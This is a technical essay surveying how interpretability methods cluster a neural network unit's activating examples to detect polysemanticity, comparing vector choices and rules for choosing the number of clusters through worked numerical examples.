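K-means groups examples whose vectors lie close together, so the choice of vector determines which examples count as similar. K-means can group the same 1,000 excerpts by topic, by the information that made the unit fire, or by how strongly the unit fired.

Suppose a neuron fires on the word "only" in a tenancy agreement ("for residential use [only]"), a recipe ("use [only] the egg whites") and a match report ("the [only] goal of the game"). Vectors that capture topic will put these texts in three clusters, although the neuron has one sense. They may also put two senses in one cluster. If another neuron fires on oven temperatures and on the word "grandmother", topic vectors may group the two because both appear in food blogs.

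| What becomes the vector | Two examples are close if |
|---|---|
| An external encoder's embedding of the text | The texts have similar content |
| The unit's input multiplied by its weights | The same parts of the input made the unit fire |
| The activations of the unit's whole layer | The layer responds to them in a similar way |
| Attributions to the layer below | The same lower-layer neurons made the unit fire |
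| The unit's activation alone | The unit fires about equally strongly |

### An external encoder

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* encodes each 512-token excerpt as one vector. Some encoders average the token vectors, so each token supplies about 0.2% of the result. In a simplified case, two excerpts on unrelated topics share one word, and their token vectors all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, except that the shared word has the same vector in both. That word raises the excerpts' cosine similarity from 0 to 1/512, or about 0.002.

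Other encoders use the vector at the final token, which can draw on everything before it. But training still favours the topic, because it typically uses pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The topic helps to match these pairs, while a single "only" in the middle of a text almost never does.

This mismatch matters less for PRISM than for some other methods, because PRISM's ranking favours excerpts that keep the unit active, and the unit may well stay active because of the topic or style. The mismatch is worst for a unit that fires on isolated words. Embedding a short window around the peak activation would help, but "residential use only" and "only the egg whites" would still get quite different vectors, though both contain "only".

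Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, criticise ordinary text embeddings because the user cannot control which property determines the clusters. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and record the highest activation of each of an autoencoder's 65,536 latents. Since the latents have labels, a user can keep only those related to tone, for example, and cluster the documents by tone alone. This works when the user knows which property matters, but someone describing an unfamiliar unit doesn't know that yet. Llama's latents also may not match the distinctions that another model's unit makes.

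### The unit's input multiplied by its weights

Foote takes the vector from the model under study. A neuron in an MLP layer receives a vector $h$, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function $\sigma$. The neuron embedding is the list of products before the neuron adds them up:

$$e = h \odot w, \qquad a = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i e_i\Big)$$

Here $w$ holds the neuron's input weights, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and $a$ is the activation. The entries of $e$ therefore add up to the neuron's pre-activation minus the bias. In GPT-2 small, $h$ and $e$ each have 768 entries.

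A three-dimensional example shows what the weights do. Let $w = (2, 0, 1)$, with no bias, and take three texts:

| Text | Vector entering the layer | Neuron embedding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| B | (2, −3, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| C | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 0, 4) | 4 |

The neuron fires equally strongly on texts A, B and C, but C activates it through a different entry. A and B differ only in the second entry, where the weight is zero, so the difference doesn't affect the neuron. Yet the vectors entering the layer have a cosine similarity of −0.38 for A and B and 0.50 for A and C, so clustering these vectors would tend to group A with C. With neuron embeddings, the similarity is 1 for A and B and 0 for A and C.

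Foote computed these embeddings for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using the vector at the token with the highest activation. Foote then used a hierarchical algorithm to merge nearby examples until the remaining groups were farther apart than a threshold set in advance.

The examples for one neuron in layer 7 formed six clusters. Examples with the same peak token merged first, followed by examples that expressed the same idea in different words. Two clusters were about numbers of events and were close together in the hierarchy. An analyst can therefore see which senses are related, which a flat list would not show.

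Foote also clustered the examples by $h$ alone, without the weights. The distances here are one minus the cosine similarity, and the figures are medians over all neurons:

| Vector | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Input without the weights | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Neuron embedding | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The weights gave tighter and better separated clusters. That doesn't prove that the clusters match the neuron's senses more closely, because multiplying by weights can have this effect on its own. The similarity of two neuron embeddings is

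$$\cos(e, e') = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\, h_i h'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 h_i'^2}}$$

so each entry counts in proportion to the square of its weight. If a few weights are large, a few entries dominate. Similarities that rest on few entries vary more from pair to pair, and a clustering algorithm will then find tighter groups that lie further apart. This could happen even with the weights of an unrelated neuron. A fairer comparison would use such weights as a control, which Foote's does not. Foote adds that neuron embeddings seemed to cause fewer clustering errors, but describes this evidence as anecdotal.

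A neuron embedding can also discard the information that separates two senses. Suppose two concepts lie along the perpendicular directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and a neuron with weights $(1, 0)$ fires on both. Both neuron embeddings are then $(1, 0)$, so no algorithm could use them to tell the concepts apart, even though the vectors entering the layer have a similarity of 0. The zero weight, which removed an irrelevant difference between texts A and B, here removes the only difference between the two concepts. A complete loss is unlikely with 768 entries, but a partial loss could well occur.

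Another of Foote's experiments shows that a low distance can occur with more varied inputs. Neuron embeddings also work for autoencoder latents, because a latent also computes a weighted sum of its input. Foote trained autoencoders with 512 latents on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with and without an extra penalty on the distance between a latent's neuron embeddings. The penalty reduced the average distance from 0.21 to 0.08 and raised the number of test images that activated a typical latent from 7 to 32.

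One of these latents responds to lines or curves across the middle of the image and makes the network more likely to answer 9, 6 or 4. Its examples have an average distance of only 0.01. Foote interprets latents like this as having a single, broad feature. Someone who wanted a label for each digit would call this one polysemantic. The distance doesn't show which description is more useful.

Foote's method also uses only one token per example. This suits a neuron that fires on isolated words, but a neuron that stays active through a passage may respond to different things at different points in it. Foote suggests combining the embeddings of several tokens in proportion to their activation.

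### The activations of the whole layer

An earlier method for image networks used the activations of every neuron in a layer. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) studied a late layer of Inception V3, an image classifier. Each of the layer's 2,048 channels produces a grid of activations over the image. The researchers averaged each grid into one number, so each image became a vector of 2,048 numbers.

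For each neuron, the method takes the 100 images with the highest activation and clusters their vectors in the layer's activation space. It first uses a hierarchical algorithm to find the number of clusters, then runs k-means and removes outliers and clusters of fewer than five images. The mean of each remaining cluster gives a direction in the activation space, called a concept vector.

Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method separated the two. Three other images, which shared a net-like pattern, formed a cluster too small to keep. Neuron 16 responds to many kinds of elliptical shape, and the method put its images in a single cluster even though the objects differed. For neuron 1, the method separated scuba divers from other underwater scenes, though O'Mahony and colleagues regard the two as related concepts.

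They also tested the resulting concepts on eight people, three of them experts. In each of four sets of images, all eight spotted the image that belonged to a different concept. They agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. Although the study was small, it is good evidence that people can recognise the groups, but it doesn't show that the distinctions matter to the neuron.

Layer activations come from the model itself, so no outside encoder is needed, but they are not specific to the unit. A photograph has the same vector for every neuron in the layer, and that vector also reflects parts of the photograph that the neuron being described doesn't respond to. For example, one neuron fires on vegetation along the horizon, and some of its images contain boats while others contain aeroplanes. Layer activations can place the boat images far from the aeroplane images, even though the neuron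 responds to the vegetation in both.

### Attributions to the layer below

That example comes from Dreyer, whose method PURE describes an image by how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to the unit's activation. For unit $k$ and a lower neuron $i$, the attribution is

$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

where $A_i$ and $A_k$ are their activations. The derivative measures how much $A_k$ changes when $A_i$ rises slightly. An attribution is large if the lower neuron is active and the unit is sensitive to it. One backward pass from the unit to the layer below gives all the attributions for an image.

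One of the units in PURE responds to both shaggy dogs and mazes. Suppose the layer below had only three neurons, for fur, straight lines and sky, with activations of (3, 0, 5) for a dog photograph and (0, 3, 5) for a maze. Both images contain a lot of sky, so these vectors have a similarity of 0.74. If the unit's derivatives are (2, 2, 0), the attributions are (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0), which have a similarity of 0 because the sky neuron no longer contributes.

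Attributions are closely related to neuron embeddings. If a unit is active and applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the layer below, each derivative is the weight $w_i$, so the attribution is $A_i w_i$, an entry of the neuron embedding. When several operations separate the two layers, the derivative also includes their effects.

In PURE, each entry of the vector belongs to a lower neuron, which may respond to something recognisable such as fur, whereas the individual entries of the vector that enters an MLP layer in GPT-2 need not correspond to anything in particular. PURE's advantage shrinks if the lower neurons are themselves polysemantic, because one lower neuron can then contribute to two of the unit's senses.

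Dreyer applied PURE to the second-to-last layer of three ResNet image classifiers. For each neuron, Dreyer used k-means with $k = 2$ to cluster the attribution vectors of the 100 most activating images. Dreyer calls each cluster centre a virtual neuron and assigns a new image to the nearest one. PURE split one ResNet-50 neuron into a virtual neuron for printed letters and another for orcas. Although the paper presents the clusters as different circuits, the main experiments trace each circuit only one layer down.

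To compare PURE with clustering by layer activations, Dreyer cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and used CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, to measure how similar the cropped images were within and between clusters. PURE's clusters were better separated than activation-based ones in all three networks, with two to five clusters. In ResNet-101 with two clusters, PURE separated the images nearly as well as clustering the cropped images with DINOv2, a strong image encoder from Meta. PURE's distances between images also correlated more strongly with CLIP's distances than activation-based distances did.

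The comparison supports the claim that PURE ignores the background, because CLIP received only the cropped part while PURE received the full image. But it also uses an external encoder as the standard, so PURE scores well when its clusters match similarity as measured by CLIP.

Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 responds to dog ears and toy windmills, apparently because both contain triangular shapes. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, so a method that correctly kept them together would get a worse score. Dreyer acknowledges this disadvantage of CLIP and asks whether the goal should be to separate images that look different or images that differ to the model.

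PURE can also fail when many of a neuron's top images belong to one class, such as lacewings (a kind of insect). The attributions for these images can be so alike that k-means puts them in one cluster and all the other images in a second, even if the others show several different things.

### Paths through a language model

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models with a method called CircuitLens. They argue that clustering text embeddings ignores the mechanisms behind an activation. Their units are the latents of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input.

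For each of 100 excerpts, CircuitLens lists the earlier latents that contributed strongly to the unit's activation. It also lists the attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and how far back each one reached. After dropping contributors that appear in too few excerpts, it compares each pair of lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, a list of contributors 1, 2 and 3 and a list of 2, 3 and 4 have a similarity of 2/4, or 0.5. A clustering algorithm then groups excerpts with similar lists.

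A latent in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B shows what this adds. In one cluster, made up of texts about anatomy, its highest activation often fell on words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the". But the earlier latents that contributed to it respond to arms and other body parts, diseases of the joints and bones, and medical procedures on animals. After phrases like "flexion in", the latent also helped the model produce words such as "knee". Judged only by the words with the highest activation, it would seem to respond to common function words.

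Golimblevskaia and colleagues found an average of 1.05 clusters per latent in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. They interpret the figure for layer 7 as clear polysemanticity, but part of that figure may come from single concepts that reach a latent by several routes. In one of their examples, a latent responds to colour words, often in descriptions of clothing. CircuitLens put white clothes in one cluster and green or black boxes and bags in another, and left out a grey mouse and a blue frock as outliers. All these excerpts shared contributors related to colours and materials, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that a single cluster would have been clearer.

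So attributions, like text embeddings, can split one sense into too many clusters. The white clothes and black bags reached the unit by partly different paths, but a reader would probably want one label for both.

### Activation strength alone

The simplest vector has one entry, the unit's own activation. La Rosa and colleagues run k-means on these numbers to divide a neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. In the example with texts A, B and C, the neuron's activation is the same for all three, so this method would group them together. It can separate two concepts only if they activate the neuron to different degrees.

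It groups locations within images, so one photograph can contribute to several ranges. For each range, a search program looks for a logical formula of up to three concepts, such as "black OR blue OR sky", using a dataset in which people have marked where each concept appears. The score of a formula $L$ is its intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(L) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap S(x, L)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup S(x, L)|}$$

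$M(x)$ is the area of image $x$ where the activation falls in the range, and $S(x, L)$ is the area where the formula is true. If $M(x)$ covers 100 pixels, $S(x, L)$ covers 150, and they overlap on 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. With "OR", a formula can cover several kinds of content at the same activation level, but the clustering does not separate them.

In the last layer of ResNet18, neuron 368 has activation ranges for windmills, closets and amusement parks, so its activation strength does separate unrelated concepts. For neuron 455, every range is about streets, and stronger activations correspond to more specific settings. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialisation. They also observed that weaker activations often cover the surroundings of the object that produces the strongest ones. Different ranges can therefore reflect different parts of one scene, or one concept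 at several levels of detail.

In 93% of the neurons that La Rosa and colleagues examined, the weakest activation range received a generic formula such as "black OR blue OR sky". Untrained networks produced the same kinds of formula in every range, which suggests that the search returns them when activations carry no particular meaning. Yet the average score was highest in the weakest range, at 0.27, and lowest in the strongest, at 0.09. Generic concepts cover large areas, so they overlap with weak activations almost everywhere.

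La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic across the full range of activation. Earlier work, which considered only the highest activations, found 31%. Much of that increase is expected, because La Rosa and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic only if the labels for all five ranges were related. They also note that the judgements are subjective.

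### When meaning and mechanism disagree

Grouping text by an external encoder's embeddings can give different results from grouping it by the model's own attributions. The most direct comparison groups a language model's answers rather than the activating examples of one unit. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

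One method represents each answer with two vectors. The first comes from an external encoder and captures the answer's meaning. The second records how much each transcoder latent active on the question's words contributed to the answer's tokens. The method computes these contributions by multiplying activations by derivatives, as PURE does, but traces them to the model's output rather than to a chosen unit.

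Some pairs of answers were close in meaning but had different attributions, and the reverse was true for others. Cho and colleagues ran k-means on each kind of vector separately and compared the results with those of a method that uses both. The table shows how spread out the clusters were at one typical setting. Lower numbers mean tighter clusters, and the two columns use different scales.

| Vectors used for clustering | Spread in meaning | Spread in attributions |
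|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | 0.13 | 42.1 |
| Attributions only | 0.18 | 29.5 |
| Both | 0.18 | 9.2 |

Clustering on one view alone gives tighter clusters in that view and looser ones in the other. The joint method's large lead in the last column is harder to interpret, because that column uses absolute distances, which the joint method minimises directly, while k-means minimises squared distances. This may explain why the joint method beats k-means even on attributions alone.

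In one example, Qwen was asked who sang "If God was one of us" and named many different artists, most of them wrong. With a coarse setting, the joint clusters separated the answers by style into those that named a solo artist with the song title in bold, those that described a band at length, and those with less formatting. The names varied widely within each cluster, so the clusters would not help someone who wanted to know which artists Qwen named, but they do reflect a difference in how it produced the answers.

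Cho and colleagues also tested whether the clusters correspond to something in the model that they could change. They picked a representative answer from each cluster, found the 5 or 10 latents with the largest attributions, and strengthened or weakened them. If these latents support the cluster, strengthening them should make its answers more likely relative to other text. The rank correlation between the size of the change and the shift towards the cluster was 0.20 to 0.35 for clusters from the joint method and −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based only on meaning.

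Cho and colleagues therefore learned almost nothing about which latents to adjust from grouping answers by meaning, while the joint method gave modest but consistent control. The same could be true of PRISM's clusters, but PRISM groups excerpts that all activate one unit rather than answers to one question. Because these excerpts already share an effect inside the model, their meaning and mechanism may be more closely related. One could test this by clustering a unit's excerpts once by text embedding and once by attribution, then counting how often both methods put the same pair of excerpts together.

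## How the number of clusters is chosen

Once every example has a vector, the method still needs a number of clusters. Too many clusters divide one sense among several, so the unit gets several descriptions of the same thing. If there are too few, two senses end up in one cluster, and their shared description may be too broad or too narrow, as can happen when the whole unit gets a single label.

Existing rules differ in what the researcher sets beforehand and in whether they can return a single cluster, which is the right answer for a monosemantic unit.

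| Rule | What the researcher sets | Can it return one cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | $k$ | Only with $k = 1$ for every unit |
| Highest silhouette score | The values of $k$ to try | No |
| Gap statistic | The values of $k$ to try, and a model of data without clusters | Yes |
| Merge threshold | The distance beyond which groups stay separate | Yes |
| HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions | The smallest cluster allowed | Yes, if the settings allow it |
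| Dirichlet-process mixture, a probability model | How readily new clusters form | Yes |

### A fixed number

A fixed $k$ is reasonable if all units represent about the same number of concepts, or if a wrong number does little harm. PRISM uses five clusters for every unit, and PURE uses two in its main experiments.

Raising $k$ may not separate out a rare sense, because k-means minimises $J$, the total squared distance between examples and their cluster centres, and a large, varied group adds far more to $J$ than a small one. Suppose a unit has a common sense with 980 examples, spread evenly from 0 to 10 on a line, and a rare sense with 20 examples, all at 15. With $k = 2$, the sensible division puts the 20 in their own cluster, where they add nothing to $J$. The other 980 have a variance of $10^2/12$, or about 8.33, so they add about 8,170.

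The alternative is to cut the large group at 5 and leave the 20 with its upper half. Each half has 490 examples and a variance of $5^2/12$, or 2.08, so it adds about 1,020. The 20 lie 7.5 from the middle of the upper half, and joining them to it adds

$$\frac{490 \times 20}{490 + 20} \times 7.5^2 \approx 1{,}080$$

The total is about 3,120, less than half the cost of the sensible division, so k-means prefers to halve the common sense. The rare sense makes up only 4% of its cluster and will probably not appear in any description. (The best cut is slightly above 5, which barely changes the total.)

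The next table extends the example to larger $k$, cutting the large group into equal parts each time.

| $k$ | $J$ if the 20 have their own cluster | $J$ if the 20 join the top part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,170 | 3,120 |
| 3 | 2,040 | 1,750 |
| 4 | 910 | 1,230 |
| 5 | 510 | 980 |

The rare sense gets its own cluster only at $k = 4$, when the common sense is split across the other three. With two or three clusters, k-means splits the common sense without separating out the rare one. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so these exact numbers won't carry over, but a common sense that occurs in many contexts is the kind of wide group that k-means tends to split.

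In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues leave it to future work to study how performance changes with the number of clusters. They also suggest trying other clustering techniques that could arrange the descriptions in a hierarchy. Testing different numbers of clusters would require a separate random baseline for each number, because the best of ten wrong descriptions will usually outscore the best of five.

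### The highest silhouette score

One way to adapt $k$ to each unit is to try several values and keep the one with the highest silhouette score. For example $i$, let $a(i)$ be its mean distance to the other examples in its cluster. Let $b(i)$ be its mean distance to the examples in the nearest other cluster. The example's score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

and the score of a division is the average over all examples. A value near 1 means that an example lies much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A value of 0 puts it on the border, and a negative value means that it lies closer to another cluster.

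For example, the points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 can be split in the middle into two clusters. For the point 0, $a$ is the mean of the distances 1 and 2, or 1.5, and $b$ is the mean of the distances 10, 11 and 12, or 11. Its score is $9.5/11$, or 0.86. The points 1 and 2 score 0.90 and 0.83, and the other three points have the same scores by symmetry, so the average is about 0.87. With three clusters, k-means has to split one of these groups, and the average falls to about 0.51, so the rule correctly picks two clusters.

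Suppose the data are instead the evenly spaced points 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, also split in the middle. For the point 0, $a$ is still 1.5 but $b$ is 4, so its score is 0.63. The points 1 and 2 score 0.67 and 0.25. The average is about 0.51, even though there is no gap in the data. Splitting the points into three pairs would give an average of 0.42, so the rule again picks two clusters.

The method could not have chosen a single cluster, because the score is undefined without a second cluster to measure $b(i)$ against. A researcher could refuse to split below some minimum score, but would have to choose that minimum carefully, since even points without any gap score 0.51 here.

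Gupta and Kumar (2025) applied this rule to channels of the image classifier ResNet-50 in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They embedded the 50 image patches that activated a channel most strongly, tried two to five clusters and kept the division with the highest silhouette. If no division scored above zero, they set the score to zero. Zero is an easy threshold to pass, given the result for evenly spaced points.

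They also compared each channel's score with the scores of randomly rotated copies of its embeddings, which were meant to represent data without clusters. But a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so a given clustering has the same silhouette score before and after. The scores can differ only because k-means starts from different random centres. This comparison therefore can't show which channels have patches that form clusters.

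The silhouette rule also depends on the divisions that k-means produces. In the example with 980 and 20 points, the k-means division for $k = 2$ scores highest, at about 0.61, just ahead of 0.60 for $k = 4$. The rule would therefore choose $k = 2$ and hide the rare sense, because its 20 points don't get their own cluster. A division with $k = 2$ that gave them one would score 0.63, but k-means never produces it.

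### The gap statistic

Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie published a standard rule in 2001 that does allow one cluster. It compares the data with reference data that have no clusters, usually points drawn at random and evenly from the same range. For each $k$, the researcher clusters both and computes

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = \overline{\log J_k^{\text{ref}}} - \log J_k$$

where $J_k$ is the value of $J$ with $k$ clusters, and the bar marks an average over many reference sets. A large gap means that $k$ clusters fit the data much better than they fit points without structure. The rule picks the smallest $k$ for which

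$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) \geq \mathrm{Gap}(k+1) - \delta_{k+1}$$

where $\delta_{k+1}$ allows for random variation among the reference sets. It therefore adds a cluster only if that improves the fit by clearly more than it would for random points.

Splitting a large set of evenly spread points in half reduces $J$ by a factor of about 4, and small random samples often show a larger drop. For the evenly spaced points 0 to 5, $J$ falls from 17.5 to 4, a factor of 4.4. This drop is no larger than expected without clusters, so the rule returns one cluster. For 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, $J$ falls from 154 to 4, a factor of 38.5, and the rule returns two clusters.

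A rule that can return one cluster can also return one when there are more. With the 980 and 20 points, going from one cluster to two reduces $J$ from about 10,130 to 3,100, a factor of 3.3. This is a smaller reduction than for evenly spread points, so the rule stops at one cluster. Twenty examples are too few to make much difference to a sum over all 1,000.

### A merge threshold

Hierarchical clustering starts with every example in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters. The researcher sets a distance at which merging stops instead of setting $k$. Foote used a cosine distance of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees between two vectors, for every neuron in GPT-2 small.

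Clustering can produce a single cluster if all the examples are similar enough, or a separate cluster for every example. O'Mahony and colleagues, who also let a hierarchical algorithm set the number of clusters, obtained a single concept for a neuron that activates most on images with dark backgrounds.

This rule works better for rare senses if it measures the distance between two groups by averaging over pairs of examples, because the size of a group then doesn't matter. In the example with 980 and 20 points, the last two parts of the common sense are 5 apart on average when they merge, regardless of the earlier merges. The rare sense is 10 away from the complete common sense. Any threshold between 5 and 10 therefore gives the right two clusters, which k-means could not find with any $k$.

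A researcher doesn't know this range in advance. A threshold of 4 would split the common sense into separate clusters, and a threshold of 11 would merge everything. Using one threshold for a whole model assumes that the same distance separates senses in every neuron and every layer. A threshold also doesn't transfer between kinds of vector, since unrelated texts may be far apart under one encoder and fairly close under another. And because cluster size isn't considered, a single odd example can form its own cluster, and the clustering doesn't show whether it is a rare sense or noise.

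Foote compared vectors with and without the neuron's weights, and the median distance between clusters was 0.73 with the weights and 0.63 without them. The threshold also affects how to read these distances. Groups less than 0.5 apart on average would have merged, so the remaining clusters had to be more than 0.5 apart with either kind of vector.

### Dense regions

HDBSCAN groups examples that lie close together and leaves those in sparse areas unassigned, as noise. It links neighbouring examples, then removes the links from longest to shortest. When a group breaks in two, the break counts as a split only if both pieces have at least a minimum number of examples. Otherwise, the smaller piece becomes noise. The result is a tree of groups within groups. The final clusters are either the groups that persist over the widest range of distances or, with a setting called "leaf", the smallest groups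 at the tips of the tree.

With a minimum cluster size of 20 or less, HDBSCAN would separate the 20 examples at 15 from the other 980, because there is a gap between them. With a minimum of 50, HDBSCAN would label the 20 as noise and they would be left undescribed. By default, the widely used Python version does not return a single cluster covering all the data, so a researcher who wants to allow that has to change a setting or treat the lack of a split as a sign of one sense.

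Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) used HDBSCAN in *DUNE* to split neurons into subunits whose outputs add up exactly to the original neuron's. For each neuron in the last layer of the image encoder DINOv2, they collected the 400,000 image regions with the highest activation. They multiplied the neuron's inputs by its weights, as Foote does, and clustered the resulting vectors. Their default minimum cluster size was 1,000 regions, so a sense accounting for less than 0.25% of the regions could not form its own cluster.

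The number of clusters varied between neurons. In one configuration, HDBSCAN found more than one cluster for 673 of the layer's 768 neurons. The example neurons that Bağcı and colleagues show have between one and eight clusters.

They also replaced HDBSCAN with k-means, keeping the same vectors and way of building subunits. This is the closest later work has come to the test that PRISM's creators left open. The k-means version used a fixed number of subunits, eight times the number of neurons. The first score in the table measures how alike a subunit's most activating images are. The second measures how well a single concept predicts the subunit's activation over the whole image set.

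| How subunits were formed | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of weights | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| K-means | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| HDBSCAN | 64.9 | 34.1 |

Both algorithms did far better than random groups. HDBSCAN produced more coherent top images, and a panel of three vision-language models ranked it above k-means, but k-means did slightly better on prediction. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the number of clusters is chosen, because HDBSCAN also leaves out ambiguous examples and gives uncertain members less weight. Those differences could make its subunits more coherent even if both algorithms used the same number of clusters.

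The number of clusters HDBSCAN finds depends heavily on the minimum cluster size, with a smaller minimum giving more clusters. Bağcı and colleagues matched the number of subunits to the size of the sparse autoencoders in their comparisons by changing either this minimum or the number of examples they collected.

For a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, they chose the version closest to 25 subunits per neuron. The three neurons they show in detail have 24, 19 and 24 subunits. One of the neurons with 24 already had a single label that scored 0.93 out of 1 in a test of how well a label predicts which new texts activate the neuron. This neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, so it may well have more than one sense, but its count of 24 mainly reflects the target of 25.

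The results are fairly stable when the settings are fixed, though the number of subunits can still depend on the settings the researcher chose. Three runs on the same DINOv2 data gave subunits with an average similarity of 92%, after a penalty for any difference in their number.

### A probability model

In a mixture model, each example comes from one of several components, each with its own distribution, and clustering means working out which component produced each example. A Dirichlet process puts no upper limit on the number of components. *Dirichlet Process Parsimonious Mixtures for clustering* (2015) explains that examples group together because parameters drawn from such a process repeat with positive probability. Examples with the same parameters form a cluster.

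One can picture the process by adding examples one at a time. After $n$ examples, the next one joins an existing cluster of size $m$ or starts a new one with probabilities

$$P(\text{join}) = \frac{m}{n + \alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new}) = \frac{\alpha}{n + \alpha}$$

The researcher sets $\alpha$, and a larger value makes new clusters more likely. With $\alpha = 1$, before the model uses the examples' vectors, the expected number of clusters among 1,000 examples is about 7.5, and the chance that all of them share one cluster is 1 in 1,000. The model then updates these figures using the vectors, and clear evidence can outweigh them, so a single cluster is still possible.

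The number of clusters also depends on the shape of the components, which are often Gaussian (bell-shaped). If the examples of a single sense are spread evenly over a wide range, several Gaussians may fit them better than one, and the model will then split that sense into too many clusters.

*DPMI* (Gupta and Kumar, ICML workshop, 2026) uses a Gaussian mixture of this type to give each neuron a polysemanticity score. The score combines the number of components with their average separation, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. This should reduce the error from over-splitting, because components that cover the same sense will tend to overlap.

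On an artificial benchmark, the rank correlation between the score and the known answer was 0.755, higher than for seven alternatives. Gupta and Kumar also tested a transformer trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock), where Fourier analysis provides an independent measure of polysemanticity. The correlation there was weak, at 0.255, though very unlikely to be due to chance. This transformer is closer than the artificial benchmark to the models researchers want to describe, because it learned its own features.

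Removing the Dirichlet process, which Gupta and Kumar call essential, lowered the correlation by only 0.040 to 0.045, so most of the score's accuracy must come from elsewhere. They also report that, across six architectures, language models are about 0.8 standard deviations more polysemantic than vision models. The weak result on modular arithmetic makes it hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the neurons themselves and how much comes from how text and image examples spread out.

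A fixed $k$ gives every neuron the same number of clusters, so that number can't be used to compare polysemanticity between models. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) criticise the fixed number as a manual heuristic in *SPICE*, and their method sets it automatically for each neuron. The method applies to both convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for image models, and they use it to compare polysemanticity across designs and at different depths. The experience with HDBSCAN suggests repeating any such comparison with other settings to see whether the same models and layers still come out as more polysemantic.

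### Merging similar descriptions

A researcher can also start with too many clusters and merge some afterwards. In the example with 980 and 20 points, k-means with $k = 4$ gives three clusters for the common sense and one for the rare sense. If the labeller writes nearly the same description for the first three, merging them leaves one cluster for each sense.

One can merge clusters automatically by embedding their descriptions, pooling the examples of those whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and asking the labeller for a new description. PRISM already computes these similarities for its polysemanticity score but keeps all five descriptions. Liu and colleagues' NeuronScope applies HDBSCAN to short statements taken from draft descriptions and never clusters the examples.

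Merging clusters by the wording of their descriptions fails when the descriptions mention different contexts for the same trigger. The neuron that fires on "only" might get one description about tenancy agreements, another about recipes and a third about football. These descriptions have little in common, so the clusters would stay separate. A vague labeller causes the opposite error. It may give two clusters with different senses the same description, such as "words in informal writing", and merging them would lose a distinction that the clustering had found.

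A better test would use the unit's activations. If one description of two clusters' pooled examples predicts activation as well as the two separate descriptions did, the researcher can merge the clusters. This takes extra labeller calls and scoring for each pair of clusters, but it would catch the redundancy in the three descriptions of "only".

Merging can fix only over-splitting. If k-means puts 20 rare examples in a cluster with 490 common ones, and the labeller describes only the common ones, comparing the finished descriptions will not recover the rare sense. When in doubt, choosing too many clusters is therefore safer than choosing too few.

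## Writing and testing a description for each cluster

Once a unit's examples are in clusters, a labeller has to work out from limited evidence what the examples in each cluster have in common. PRISM, for instance, gives its labeller neither the other clusters nor any texts that leave the unit inactive, so the labeller can't check whether its description wrongly covers them.

### Themes in random groups

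In *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models*, Miller and Alexander (2024) studied how readily people and a language model name a group of texts. They embedded 38,639 Twitter biographies and divided them into ten clusters. For each cluster, 39 reviewers saw the ten most frequent words and 20 random biographies, and either wrote a name or answered "None". ChatGPT did the same task 39 times. Most reviewers could not name a cluster of general self-descriptions, but ChatGPT named all ten.

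ChatGPT's names for these clusters were mostly reasonable. However, it also gave fairly consistent names, from one run to the next, to clusters that Miller and Alexander had made by assigning biographies at random. Miller and Alexander think this is because all the biographies came from people who had mentioned Donald Trump on Twitter, so even a random sample has a political theme.

A unit's activating examples also share whatever activates the unit, so even a random fifth of them would probably get a sensible description. Miller and Alexander recommend repeating any clustering with random groups for comparison, which here would mean dividing a unit's examples into five random groups and describing each one. If those descriptions score as well as the ones from real clusters, the clustering has added nothing. PRISM's random baseline doesn't test this because it uses descriptions of other neurons.

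### The topic instead of the trigger

Texts in a cluster can have several things in common, and not all of them activate the unit. For the neuron that fires on "only", one cluster might consist of tenancy agreements, so "rental contracts" and "the word 'only'" would both fit every excerpt. PRISM puts brackets around the word, but it prompts for an overarching concept, so the description could still be "rental contracts".

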